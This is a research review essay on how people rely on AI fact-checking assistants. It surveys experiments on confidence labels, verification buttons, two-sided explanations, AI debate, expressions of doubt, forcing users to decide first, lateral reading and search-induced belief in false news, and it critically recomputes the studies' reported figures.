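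Once participants learned whether the answer was right, its correctness had a very large effect on their trust, and the choice of indicator no longer made a detectable difference. Participants lost more trust when a wrong answer had carried a high-confidence signal than when it had carried a low-confidence one, so a company that labels its answers as reliable may lose more trust when they are wrong.

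The source icons might have mattered more if participants could have opened the sources. Participants saw only static images and did not have to act on the answer, so the experiment tested the icons only as a cue. The icons had little effect, and an icon that looks the same beside a right and a wrong dose does not help a reader tell them apart.

Most participants received a low-stakes question or had no personal interest in the answer, but they still trusted medical answers less than answers about plants or physics. In the survey, 79% of people said it was important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health or medical advice. But in the experiment, the indicators had weaker effects on medical questions than on the others. Knowing that a question is important seems to make people more cautious without making the indicators more useful to them.

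### Giving people a button to check

Liao and Sundar tested whether an easier way to verify answers would make people more sceptical of a chatbot that was always wrong. McVerry (2026) describes the study in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. The 477 participants thought they were helping to test a health assistant. Each sent it one question from a list and received a false answer, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

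The assistant wrote in a conversational style for some participants and a less conversational one for others. The researchers also varied what help participants had in checking its answers. One group had none, and a second saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. A third had a button that showed whether evidence backed the answer, and a fourth had to press that button before continuing.

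People found the conversational assistant more credible, even though its information was just as wrong. The warning icon alone did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who pressed a button, and they were also less likely to accept the false claims.

Nearly half of the people who had the option checked the answer, a far larger share than opened links in most of the other studies. Pressing one button beside a single answer takes less effort than choosing among several links and reading a web page. Participants also believed they were testing a new product, which may have encouraged them to try its features. People who see the button under every answer for months might press it less often.

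People who choose to press an optional button may already be more suspicious than those who don't. The group that had to press it is a better test of whether checking itself lowers trust, but McVerry does not report that group's results separately. The chatbot also never gave a correct answer, so a tool that made people doubt everything would have done just as well in this experiment. The next step would be to offer the same button beside correct answers and see whether people who press it trust those answers more.

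## Showing doubt, both sides, or asking the user first

An optional button can help only the people who press it. Other designs are meant to make every user think, by showing arguments against the verdict, showing how uncertain it is, or holding it back.

### Arguments for and against

Two-sided explanations are meant to let readers weigh the case against a verdict as well as the case for it. Palod and colleagues compared them with other displays, using five groups of 25 high-school graduates. Participants judged an AI's answers to maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The problems were too hard for most of them, so they had to rely on the text beside each answer. The answers came from DeepSeek R1, whose full reasoning traces are public, and half were wrong. Participants lost 25 cents for each misjudgement.

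The paper reports precision (the share of accepted answers that were right) and recall (the share of right answers that people accepted). Since half the answers were wrong,

wrong answers accepted = recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision

which gives the rates in the table.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 8 points |
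| Explanation supporting it | 75% | 58% | 17 points |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 13 points |
| Full trace | 76% | 55% | 21 points |
| Arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% | 21 points |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces are "persuasive but not informative" and that only the two-sided text improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong, but their own figures contradict this. The trace raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by only two, and people who saw it were as accurate as people who saw the two-sided text (60.4%). It also lowered the false-trust rate from 47% with the answer alone to 42%, close to the 41% with the two-sided text.

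The statistical tests do not support the claim either. They compared every display with the two-sided text and found no significant difference between that text and the trace in accuracy (*p* = 0.933) or in acceptance of wrong answers (*p* = 0.139). No test compared the trace with the answer alone, but dividing the reported odds ratios gives an estimate. By this estimate, showing the trace instead of the answer alone multiplied the odds of accepting a right answer by about 2.2 (1.57 ÷ 0.70) and left the odds of accepting a wrong one almost unchanged (1.40 ÷ 1.39).

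The description fits one-sided explanations a little better, since people accepted more wrong answers with them than with the two-sided text (*p* = 0.017). People were also more accurate with the two-sided text than with the answer alone (*p* = 0.032). Neither result would remain significant after correcting for the four comparisons made on each measure, and the groups were small, so the ranking of the displays is uncertain.

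Participants accepted 87% of answers when they said the trace helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, and 36% when they said it didn't. The paper's figures imply that the AI was wrong about 45% of the time in the first case and 56% in the second. An unhelpful trace was therefore a slight sign of a wrong answer, but participants reacted to it far more strongly than the difference in error rates justified.

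The two-sided text makes people more likely to reject the AI's answer when it is right. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 80% of the time, they would score about 65% with the two-sided text and 70% with the trace, compared with 58% with the answer alone. The two-sided text would beat the trace only if the AI were wrong more than half the time.

Some of the lost acceptance may come from objections with no substance. In one example, the AI had solved an integral correctly, and the case against it listed possible mistakes, such as treating an even function as odd, without showing that the AI had made any of them. A reader who doesn't know calculus may take such an objection seriously.

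Tests on factual claims were less encouraging. Si and colleagues found that showing opposing arguments also reduced how much people benefited from correct verdicts, and Jain and colleagues found no clear effect from showing opposing outputs.

### Debates between AIs

In a debate, unlike in a two-sided explanation, two AIs arguing opposite sides rebut each other's points, and a judge decides between them. AI safety researchers proposed debate as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. They hoped that a false claim would be harder to defend than to expose. A debate also lets a novice see which side can answer objections, which Goldman described as one of the signs of expertise.

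Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people to judge claims about Covid-19, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer airborne germs than surgical ones. Half the participants had mainstream views of the pandemic and half were sceptical. They gave their own answer first, then questioned either two copies of GPT-4o that argued opposite sides over three rounds, or a single copy that argued for the side the researchers assigned. The single copy was on the wrong side about half the time. All the AIs could cite reference sources.

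Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with the single adviser went from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate's advantage was clear among people with mainstream views, who were 71% accurate after a debate and 56% accurate after a single adviser. Among sceptics the figures were 69% and 64%, a difference that could be due to chance. Debate also improved people's confidence ratings, with a Brier score of 0.231 compared with 0.335. But the debate score is only slightly better than 0.25, the score for answering 50% every time.

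An adviser that is wrong half the time is a weak comparison for a debate. In the paper, people ended up with the right answer 84% of the time when the single adviser was right and 37% when it was wrong. At those rates, an adviser that was right more than about 70% of the time would lead people to the right answer more often than a debate would. With an adviser as accurate as Jain and colleagues' assistant, people would be right about 78% of the time. The debate format gives both sides equal standing and withholds the AI's own view of which is correct, which is useful information if the AI is usually right.

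*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 and scientific topics that few people know well, such as mirror life. Each participant judged one claim. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate (*p* = 0.028), whereas with a single adviser it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so it might have improved somewhat anyway, and it finished only about eight points above that level.

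Carro and colleagues also asked some people about a related claim that the debate had not covered. They report that the benefit carried over, but the rise from 50.6% to 58.4% was not significant (*p* = 1.0).

Their summary of earlier work explains part of the variation. Debate did better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. One study found that debate helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at classifying answers. A verification assistant has usually read pages that its user has not, so fact-checking may be one of the better cases for debate.

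Reading a debate takes time, however. Sessions in the Covid-19 study averaged about 11 minutes per claim. The later debates were shorter, with up to 600 words in all, but that is still a lot to read about a single social media post.

### Saying "I'm not sure"

A phrase of doubt takes only a second to read, but Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found in *Relying on the Unreliable* that language models of a few years ago seldom offered one, even when their answers were wrong. Prompting the models to state their confidence did not solve this, as on average 47% of their confident answers were wrong. Training may have contributed, because the people whose preferences were used to train models tended to mark down answers that expressed uncertainty.

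In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), some of the researchers who later ran the Theta experiment tested how such phrases affect users. They gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Everyone could search the web, and most also had an AI search assistant, which was right on four of the questions. For two groups, a random half of the assistant's answers began with a phrase of doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but..."). The table shows the estimates from the researchers' statistical models.

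| Group | Gave the assistant's answer | Gave the right answer | Searched the web |
|---|---|---|---|
| No doubt expressed | 80.9% | 63.9% | 19.1% |
| First-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% | 27.0% |
| Impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% | 23.2% |
| No assistant (answers matched by coincidence) | 58.4% | 74.2% | 92.9% |

Expressing the AI's doubt in the first person made people more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggested this was because they accepted fewer wrong answers. Impersonal doubt had a smaller effect, which could be due to chance.

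The researchers placed the phrases at random, so the phrases could not have shown people which answers were wrong. They seem to have prompted people to check. People in the first-person group did their own search for 34% of the answers that expressed doubt and 23% of the others. But they were about equally accurate on both, so seeing some doubt may have made them more careful with all the answers.

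People took about 2.1 minutes per question with or without the phrases. But those who saw first-person doubt were less willing to use the assistant again (2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25), which gives companies a reason to leave it out. The experiment also doesn't show that an assistant that expresses doubt is better than none. People who worked alone were at least as accurate and took 1.6 minutes per question, though the assistant in the experiment was wrong half the time.

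Expressing doubt that matches the model's confidence should help more, as it did in Steyvers and colleagues' study. Developers can now also express doubt about individual words or steps. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested this in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* with 192 people, using similar medical questions and uncertainty scores from GPT-4o-mini. One group saw a single score for the whole answer, another saw a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, and a third saw the doubtful words shaded red.

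More detail did not make people more careful. Shading individual words led people to agree with the AI more often. The diagram made them less likely to search the web or open the links provided, apparently because they relied on the scores instead. None of the formats reliably improved accuracy. Similarly, explaining the assistant's certainty made no detectable difference in Warren and colleagues' experiment. The formats also looked very different, so their design may have affected the results as well as the level of detail.

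An assistant that says "I'm not sure" gives people a reason to look elsewhere. If it shows a diagram of scores instead, they have more of its output to study, and those scores may be wrong in the same places as the answer.

### Deciding before seeing the verdict

An assistant can also make users form an opinion before it gives its own. Designers call this a cognitive forcing function. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where staff may have to complete a checklist or consider an alternative diagnosis before they act (*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, 2026).

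In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of presenting an AI's suggestions with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In one version, people had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion and explanation, and could then change their minds. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they had to click to see it. The table shows how often people found the right ingredient.

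| Display | All meals | Meals the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 56% | 8% |
| Forcing designs | 57% | 27% |

The forcing designs helped people catch the AI's mistakes, but on the meals the AI got wrong, people using these designs were still right less often than people working alone. Overall accuracy barely changed. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, accuracy on the other three quarters would have fallen from about 72% to 67%. If the AI were right roughly 80% of the time, the gain and the loss would cancel out, and if it were more accurate than that, the forcing designs would lower overall accuracy. These are rough estimates from rounded figures.

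The three forcing designs did not differ significantly. Making people commit to an answer may therefore help no more than a 30-second delay does. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and those who trusted the AI or liked the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. A company that chose its display by user preference could easily pick one that hides errors.

Buçinca and colleagues also warn that forcing designs mostly benefit people who enjoy thinking hard, but the evidence for this is mixed. When the AI was wrong, only those people clearly improved on the whole task, which included choosing a replacement. However, both groups improved by nearly the same amount at finding the ingredient, from 8% to 29% for people who enjoy thinking hard and from 9% to 26% for everyone else.

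In Chen, Gao and Liang's more recent hiring study, people who decided first still gave the AI's advice too much weight. Asking users to decide first may suit fact-checking less well than nutrition, since many people ask about a claim because they have no idea whether it is true.

### Judging one step at a time

People can stop and think at more points when a claim has several parts. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025), 233 people checked ten such claims and were given documents from Wikipedia. The study's system used older models, including GPT-3.5, to split each claim into three smaller ones. It checked each part against the documents and combined the results into a verdict, which was right for seven of the ten claims.

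All four groups judged each claim themselves before seeing the system's verdict. Two groups judged the claim as a whole. One of them then saw only the verdict, and the other also saw the system's three steps and its answer to each. The third group judged each of the three parts in turn before seeing the system's steps and verdict. The fourth did the same and also rated how useful each document was. The table's figures for how often people accepted right and wrong verdicts are calculated from the paper's accuracy figures for each claim.

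| What people did and saw | Right verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts accepted | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged the whole claim, saw the verdict | 86% | 66% | 71% |
| Judged the whole claim, saw the verdict and steps | 86% | 76% | 67% |
| Judged each part, saw the verdict and steps | 80% | 66% | 66% |
| Judged each part, rated documents, saw the verdict and steps | 74% | 68% | 62% |

The first two rows bear directly on whether an assistant should show its steps. Seeing the steps made people worse at telling right verdicts from wrong ones, because they accepted 10 percentage points more of the wrong verdicts and no more of the right ones. When people started with the right answer and then saw a wrong verdict, they kept their answer 73% of the time if they saw only the verdict, compared with 47% if they also saw the steps.

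He and colleagues conclude that working through the steps helps when the system's advice is misleading, but it helped only in comparison with seeing the steps without working through them. People who judged each step accepted wrong verdicts just as often as people who saw only the verdict, and they accepted fewer right ones. Working through the steps seems to have undone the harm from showing them, while making people somewhat too reluctant to accept correct verdicts.

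However, only three verdicts were wrong, and the results for them varied. For a claim about a moth, 26% of people who judged each part rejected the wrong verdict, compared with 9% of those who saw only the verdict. For a claim about the Orient Express company, people who judged each part did worse, with 15% rejecting the wrong verdict compared with 33%.

The underreliance may have come from gaps in the evidence. One claim was about Adrian Haynes, a Wampanoag chief who had served in the US Navy. The system correctly called it true, but the documents did not settle one of its three parts. Of the people who saw only the verdict, 80% accepted it, compared with 50% of those who had judged each part. A similar gap did little harm for a false claim about a BBC economics editor, perhaps because people who cannot confirm a detail lean towards "false", which was correct in that case.

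People who judged the individual parts more accurately also did better on the whole claims, scoring 70% against 58% for the rest. They may have been better at fact-checking already, and even they did no better than the average person who saw only the verdict. Asking people to rate the documents added mental effort without making their judgements of the parts more accurate. The researchers allowed half an hour for the ten claims in that version.

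None of these groups could correct a step and have the system work out the verdict again. A design that asks users to approve each step would need that feature for their corrections to affect the verdict. He and colleagues cite an earlier fact-checking study, by a different Nguyen, in which wrong predictions misled people much less often when they could change the system's inputs and see its prediction update.

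## Lateral reading and whether users learn to check

Most of these designs keep people's attention on the assistant's own screen. Professional fact-checkers, by contrast, soon leave an unfamiliar website to look up who runs it. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) gave the habit that name because fact-checkers open a row of browser tabs and move across them, while most other people read down the page.

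### Historians, fact-checkers and students

Wineburg and McGrew watched 45 people judge live websites: ten historians with doctorates, ten fact-checkers from news and fact-checking organisations, and 25 first-year students at Stanford. Participants thought aloud and could go anywhere on the web. The paper describes three of the six tasks.

In one task, participants had up to ten minutes to compare articles about bullying on two websites. One belonged to the American Academy of Pediatrics, which has 64,000 members. The other belonged to the American College of Pediatricians, which has perhaps 200 to 500 members and broke away from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. The College's article advised schools not to treat any group of pupils as particularly at risk of bullying, which would rule out programmes to protect gay pupils.

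Another task used an article on minimumwage.com that argued higher wages would raise food prices and eliminate jobs. The site's "About" page lists the Employment Policies Institute, a self-described non-profit research organisation, as its parent. The site and the institute are both products of Berman and Company, a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels, but neither website mentions the firm.

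The remaining task began with a news report about *Vergara v. California*, a lawsuit over teachers' job security brought in the name of nine school pupils. Participants had five minutes to find out who had paid the legal bill, which was more than a million dollars. The answer was David Welch, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur.

| Measure | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time before leaving the College's first page | 32 s | 88 s | 100 s |
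| Never left that page | None | 2 of 10 | 9 of 25 |
| Score for judging the College, out of 2 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Score for judging the Academy, out of 2 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Score for judging minimumwage.com, out of 4 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Traced minimumwage.com to Berman | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 25 |
| Average time to do so | 3 min 25 s | 6 min | 6 min 59 s |
| Average time to find Welch's name | 2 min 8 s | 2 min 1 s | 1 min 42 s |
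| Score for the lawsuit task, out of 4 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

One fact-checker spent eight seconds on the College's page, then searched for the organisation's name and read its Wikipedia entry. When he returned to the article after 80 seconds, he recognised the phrase "no group should be singled out" as code for gay pupils and pupils of colour. He said he would never have known this from the article alone.

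Seven of the ten historians never looked into the organisation behind the article. Seven also mentioned its references as a sign of quality. One called it "pretty reliable" because a doctor had written it and it cited experts, though she never left the page to check. Among the students, 60% judged the College more reliable than the Academy. One student liked its bullet points and lack of advertising.

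The fact-checkers were slowest on the lawsuit because they chose their sources more carefully. One spent nearly 20 seconds reading the list of search results before opening any. She skipped the first three, all from Welch's organisation, and opened three news reports and Wikipedia. Wineburg and McGrew call this click restraint. A student found Welch's name 16 seconds sooner on a campaign site run by a teachers' union, and accepted it without remarking on who ran the site. Both answers were right, but the student had no good reason to be sure.

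### Why close reading misled able people

The historians and students mostly examined features that a website's owner controls. Anyone can write an abstract, cite respected journals and register an address ending in ".org". Wineburg and McGrew compare the mistake to Tversky and Kahneman's representativeness heuristic, in which people judge whether something belongs to a category by how closely it resembles a typical member. The College's site looked like that of a medical organisation, so people treated it as one.

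Careful reading also cannot supply a fact that is missing from the page. Reading minimumwage.com more closely would not have revealed Berman and Company. In the lawsuit task, one historian found the original court filing and studied it for nearly three of his five minutes. Historians learn to look for primary sources, but the filing never mentioned Welch.

However, the College's mission statement and its positions on abortion and marriage were a few clicks away, and Wineburg said in Stanford News' *Stanford scholars observe 'experts'* that it was "extremely easy" to see what the group stood for. People who stayed on the site might have learned this if they had looked beyond the article.

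The tasks also favoured lateral reading, because two of the three websites everyone judged looked more neutral than they were. The groups were small, and two of the historians worked much like the fact-checkers.

People who leave a page to check it also need to know how to search and which sources to trust. Another historian tried to investigate minimumwage.com but typed its name as separate words. All the results came from the organisation she was investigating, so she gave up and went back to the site.

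### What an assistant could show about its sources

An assistant's explanation is often fluent, well organised and full of references, all features that impressed the historians. A long explanation encourages people to read down the screen, when it may be more useful to check who published the evidence.

Suppose an assistant checks a claim about wages and accurately quotes minimumwage.com. The quotation supports the verdict and the link works, so a user who checks both will find nothing wrong. The user would have a reason for doubt if the assistant also noted that a lobbying firm for restaurants runs the site and linked to the newspaper that reported this.

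This is an inference from how people read websites, since Wineburg and McGrew's study involved no AI. The display experiments by Jain, Kim and Warren and their colleagues did not test such a note, and Warren and colleagues left out even the sources' names. Source icons made little difference to trust in the later experiment by Warren, Eser and colleagues, but a logo shows only how a source presents itself. A direct test would show everyone the same quotations and tell only some people who funds each source and what others have reported about it. It would include both right and wrong verdicts, to check whether the notes simply made people doubt everything.

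A note written by the assistant may be wrong, and a label such as "unreliable source" would be another bare verdict for users to accept or reject. Linking to outside reporting would at least let them check it. Knowing who published a passage also doesn't show whether the passage supports the verdict. In the tea-bag case, the user needed to read the quotation closely, because the source's reputation would not have revealed the mistake. The fact-checker who investigated the College read its article closely and also researched the organisation, which helped him understand the article.

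### Teaching people to read laterally

Schools and colleges have taught these methods with some success. In a district-wide field study, *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (2021), Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues trained high school teachers to give six one-hour lessons over three months in a compulsory government course. According to the researchers' later summary of the study, students in these classes became significantly better at judging the credibility of online content.

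In a smaller study, McGrew and a California teacher gave 68 history students aged about 16 or 17 eight lessons over a semester. Maryland Today's *Evaluating Info Like a Pro* reports that on one task, the share who gave a relevant explanation of why a source was trustworthy rose from 25% to 71%. One test was about the labour leader Cesar Chavez and the other about the birth control campaigner Margaret Sanger, so a difference in difficulty could explain some of the rise.

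*Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) compared 136 first-year students who had lessons on lateral reading with 94 who had the usual civics course. All 230 attended a public university with open admissions, where almost half the students were the first in their families to attend college. Four instructors each taught both kinds of class. The lateral reading lessons took six class sessions, with three online assignments. Students learned to look for trusted coverage of a claim, find the original source and investigate whoever had published it, often starting with Wikipedia.

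Before and after the lessons, students rated how much they trusted four pieces of online content and explained why. Some of the content was false, such as an article promoting baking soda as a cancer treatment, and some was surprising but true, such as a story about a school district that armed its students with rocks. The table shows how many students both searched outside the page and reached the right conclusion.

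| Type of content | Lessons: before | Lessons: after | Usual course: before | Usual course: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 1.5% | 28.7% | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Claim from an interest group | 1.5% | 14.2% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Science or medical article | 2.2% | 24.3% | 2.2% | 0% |
| Possible fake news | 2.2% | 43.7% | 2.2% | 1.1% |

The lessons had a large effect, but students who took them still met this standard on only about one problem in four. The standard required both a search and a correct judgement, so someone who correctly distrusted the baking soda article without searching did not count as a success. The figures therefore do not measure how much the lessons improved students' judgements alone. Students who took the lessons may also have been more likely to mention their searches when they explained their ratings.

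Students who attempted more of the assignments scored higher, perhaps because practice helped or because keener students both attempted more and scored better. The final test came only about two weeks after the last lessons, and Brodsky and colleagues say it is not known whether the improvement lasts.

An assistant is more likely to offer a short tip than a six-session course. *Lateral reading and monetary incentives to spot disinformation about science* (Panizza, Ronzani and colleagues, 2022) tested a pop-up that recommended lateral reading and click restraint. In two online experiments, 5,387 people rated whether the content of a Facebook-style post about science was scientifically valid, and they could leave the page to investigate. In the first experiment, some people saw the pop-up beforehand and others could double their fee of £0.70 by judging the post correctly.

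Both the pop-up and the money led more people to use fact-checkers' methods. The money made people more accurate overall, while the pop-up improved accuracy only when they did not know the source. This makes sense because looking up a publisher helps most when the reader knows nothing about it. Together, the pop-up and the money worked better than either alone, which suggests that some people lack the method and others lack a reason to use it.

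### When searching makes false stories more believable

Searching can also mislead people. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which Americans judged popular news articles, usually within two or three days of publication. The most common answer among six professional fact-checkers determined whether each article counted as true or as false or misleading.

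In studies 1 and 5, the researchers asked one group to search online and compared it with a group that wasn't asked to. In the other three, the same people rated an article before and after searching. The table shows how much searching increased the share of articles people called true. The last column, calculated from these figures, is the threshold above which the share of true articles among those people check is high enough for searching to make people more accurate overall.

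| Study | False articles called true | True articles called true | Searching helps if this share is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New articles | +5.7 points | +7.2 points | 44% |
| 2. New articles, rated twice | +7.1 points | +2.1 points (may be chance) | 77% |
| 3. Study 2's articles, months later | +6.6 points | +4.7 points | 58% |
| 4. Articles about Covid-19, rated twice | +6.7 points | +3.0 points (may be chance) | 69% |
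| 5. New articles, with searches recorded | +10.7 points | +15 points | 42% |

Searching increased belief in false articles in every study. In study 2, 17.6% of people who had correctly called an article false changed their answer to "true" after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true switched to "false".

But searching often increased belief in true articles too, so part of the effect was a general shift towards believing. According to Wack and Warren, about half the posts that Grok judged true or false on X were true. If about half of the articles were true, searching would slightly improve accuracy at the rates found in studies 1 and 5 and slightly reduce it at the rates found in the other three. Asking people for a first answer may partly explain the difference, because many had already called the true articles true and had little room to improve.

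To find out why searching misled people, the researchers recorded the top ten Google results participants saw in study 5. Among people searching about false articles, 38% saw at least one news site that NewsGuard rated unreliable, compared with 15% of those searching about true ones. Belief in false articles rose among people whose results included a substantial share of unreliable sites, but not among those who saw only very reliable ones. This comparison does not prove that the results changed people's minds, because people who use different search terms may also differ in other ways.

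Aslett and colleagues explain the pattern with "data voids", search terms for which few reliable pages exist. One false article warned of an "engineered famine" caused by Covid-19 lockdowns and vaccine mandates. Searches that included "engineered famine" returned an unreliable site 63% of the time, while searches that used "famine" without "engineered" never did. Publishers of false stories often copy one another, so a search for their wording can return several pages that seem to confirm the story independently. Goldman's analysis shows why such copies should not make a reader more confident.

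In about 9% of searches, people pasted in an article's headline or web address. Of these searches, 77% returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. Some of the unreliable results were the original article, but the gap remained large after excluding those results (57% and 18%). People with weaker digital skills were more likely to search this way.

The labels "true" and "false" were uncertain because the fact-checkers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). When the researchers kept only false articles whose label would not change if one fact-checker changed their mind, the effect was in the same direction but was no longer statistically significant in two of four studies.

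Nieman Lab, which covers journalism, contrasted these results with the common advice to open new tabs and search. The results are evidence against simply telling people to search, but they do not directly test lateral reading. Aslett and colleagues note that courses such as Stanford's Civic Online Reasoning teach much more than searching, and say lateral reading deserves further testing. A lateral reader would ask who published the famine story and choose carefully among the search results, whereas someone who pastes in the headline checks only whether other pages repeat it.

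Searching can also reduce belief in falsehoods. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated misleading videos before and after looking for information online. Their average credibility rating fell from 2.2 to 1.9 after searching. They already doubted the videos, which may have affected what they looked for. Pages that debunked the videos may also have been easy to find.

An assistant that searches for a claim's exact words could fall into the same data voids as a person. If the assistant showed its search terms, a user could notice that it had searched only for "engineered famine" and ask it to try a neutral phrase. Search terms are short and easy to read, so they may be among the more useful steps to show, though none of these experiments tested that.

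### How people judge news after using an AI

An assistant that investigates claims well could teach users to do the same or give them less reason to learn. Rani, Danry and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab followed 67 people over four weeks as they judged whether headline-image pairs were real or AI-generated fakes (*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, 2025).

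In each of three sessions, two weeks apart, participants judged four pairs alone. They then discussed the same pairs with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which searched the web and argued for the right answer. After the discussion, they judged those pairs again, and then judged new pairs without help. Beforehand, the researchers had removed the six pairs that the chatbot got wrong, leaving 49, so the chatbot should almost always have been right.

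The chatbot raised accuracy on the pairs people discussed with it by about 21 percentage points. But on the new pairs at the end of each session, accuracy fell 15.3 percentage points from the first session to the last, or a little over half a pair out of four. Nearly all of the decline came from people failing to spot fakes.

MIT's own news office reported in June 2026 that unassisted performance had fallen by 15 points "compared to before the study started" (Conner-Simons, 2026, *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*). But that figure compares two tests that people took just after using the chatbot. On the tests they took at the start of each session, before using it, accuracy fell by only 6.8 points over the four weeks, which could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −15.3 to +1.7).

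If using the chatbot had done lasting damage to people's skills, the damage should also have appeared at the start of later sessions. The larger decline at the end of sessions may reflect tiredness or a short-lived habit of relying on the chatbot, as Rani and colleagues acknowledge. No group did the same tasks without the AI, so the decline could also have come from boredom or, if the later pairs were harder, from the material. The results are better evidence that people learned little than that they suffered lasting damage. The confidence interval for the start of sessions includes at most a small improvement, though 27% of participants came to believe that the AI was teaching them.

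The way the chatbot taught may have mattered. Participants whose conversations included guiding questions were better at spotting fakes alone, both before using the AI (*r* = 0.46) and afterwards (*r* = 0.29). Those whose chatbot gave away the answer at the start did worse in the tests before using it (*r* = −0.31). This fits the idea that people learn more when they have to think before they see a verdict, but the evidence is weak because the researchers examined many correlations and the chatbot may have responded differently to people who were already good at the task.

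A study at the Technical University of Munich gives a more hopeful result. In *Beyond AI*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) showed 31 people nine social media posts about climate change. Participants judged three posts alone, three with AI help and three more alone. The help was credibility ratings and explanations from ChatGPT 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and participants could ask either chatbot more questions.

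On a scale from −5 (not credible) to +5 (completely credible), the average rating was −1.20 before the AI help, −2.29 with it and −1.98 after it ended. In their written reasons, people relied less on what they already knew and more on evidence than at the start, even after the AI help ended.

All nine posts paired a genuine scientific map with a misleading headline, so someone who had only become more suspicious of everything would have appeared to improve. Liu and colleagues do not treat the extra scepticism as better calibration. Their study also had no group that worked without AI throughout, so practice could explain some of the change. Unassisted raters in the study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues became more accurate with experience.

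The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The MIT team used both real and fake items, so it could measure whether people could tell them apart, and it found no lasting gain. The Munich team found more doubt and more attention to evidence, but could not tell whether people would also doubt accurate posts.

Neither study compared bare verdicts with visible steps. The MIT chatbot always gave arguments and evidence, and the Munich ratings always came with explanations. Seeing an assistant look up a source may teach people to do it themselves, as the classroom demonstrations in Brodsky and colleagues' study did. But those students also practised on their own, whereas one MIT participant said the chatbot had done the cross-checking, "so I was fairly passive in this process".

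To settle whether users learn to check claims, researchers would need to randomly assign people to an assistant that gives only verdicts, one that also shows its sources and searches, or no assistant. Weeks later, everyone would judge new true and false claims on their own. A fourth group could do the searches themselves before seeing the assistant's work, which would show whether people learn from watching or need the practice.
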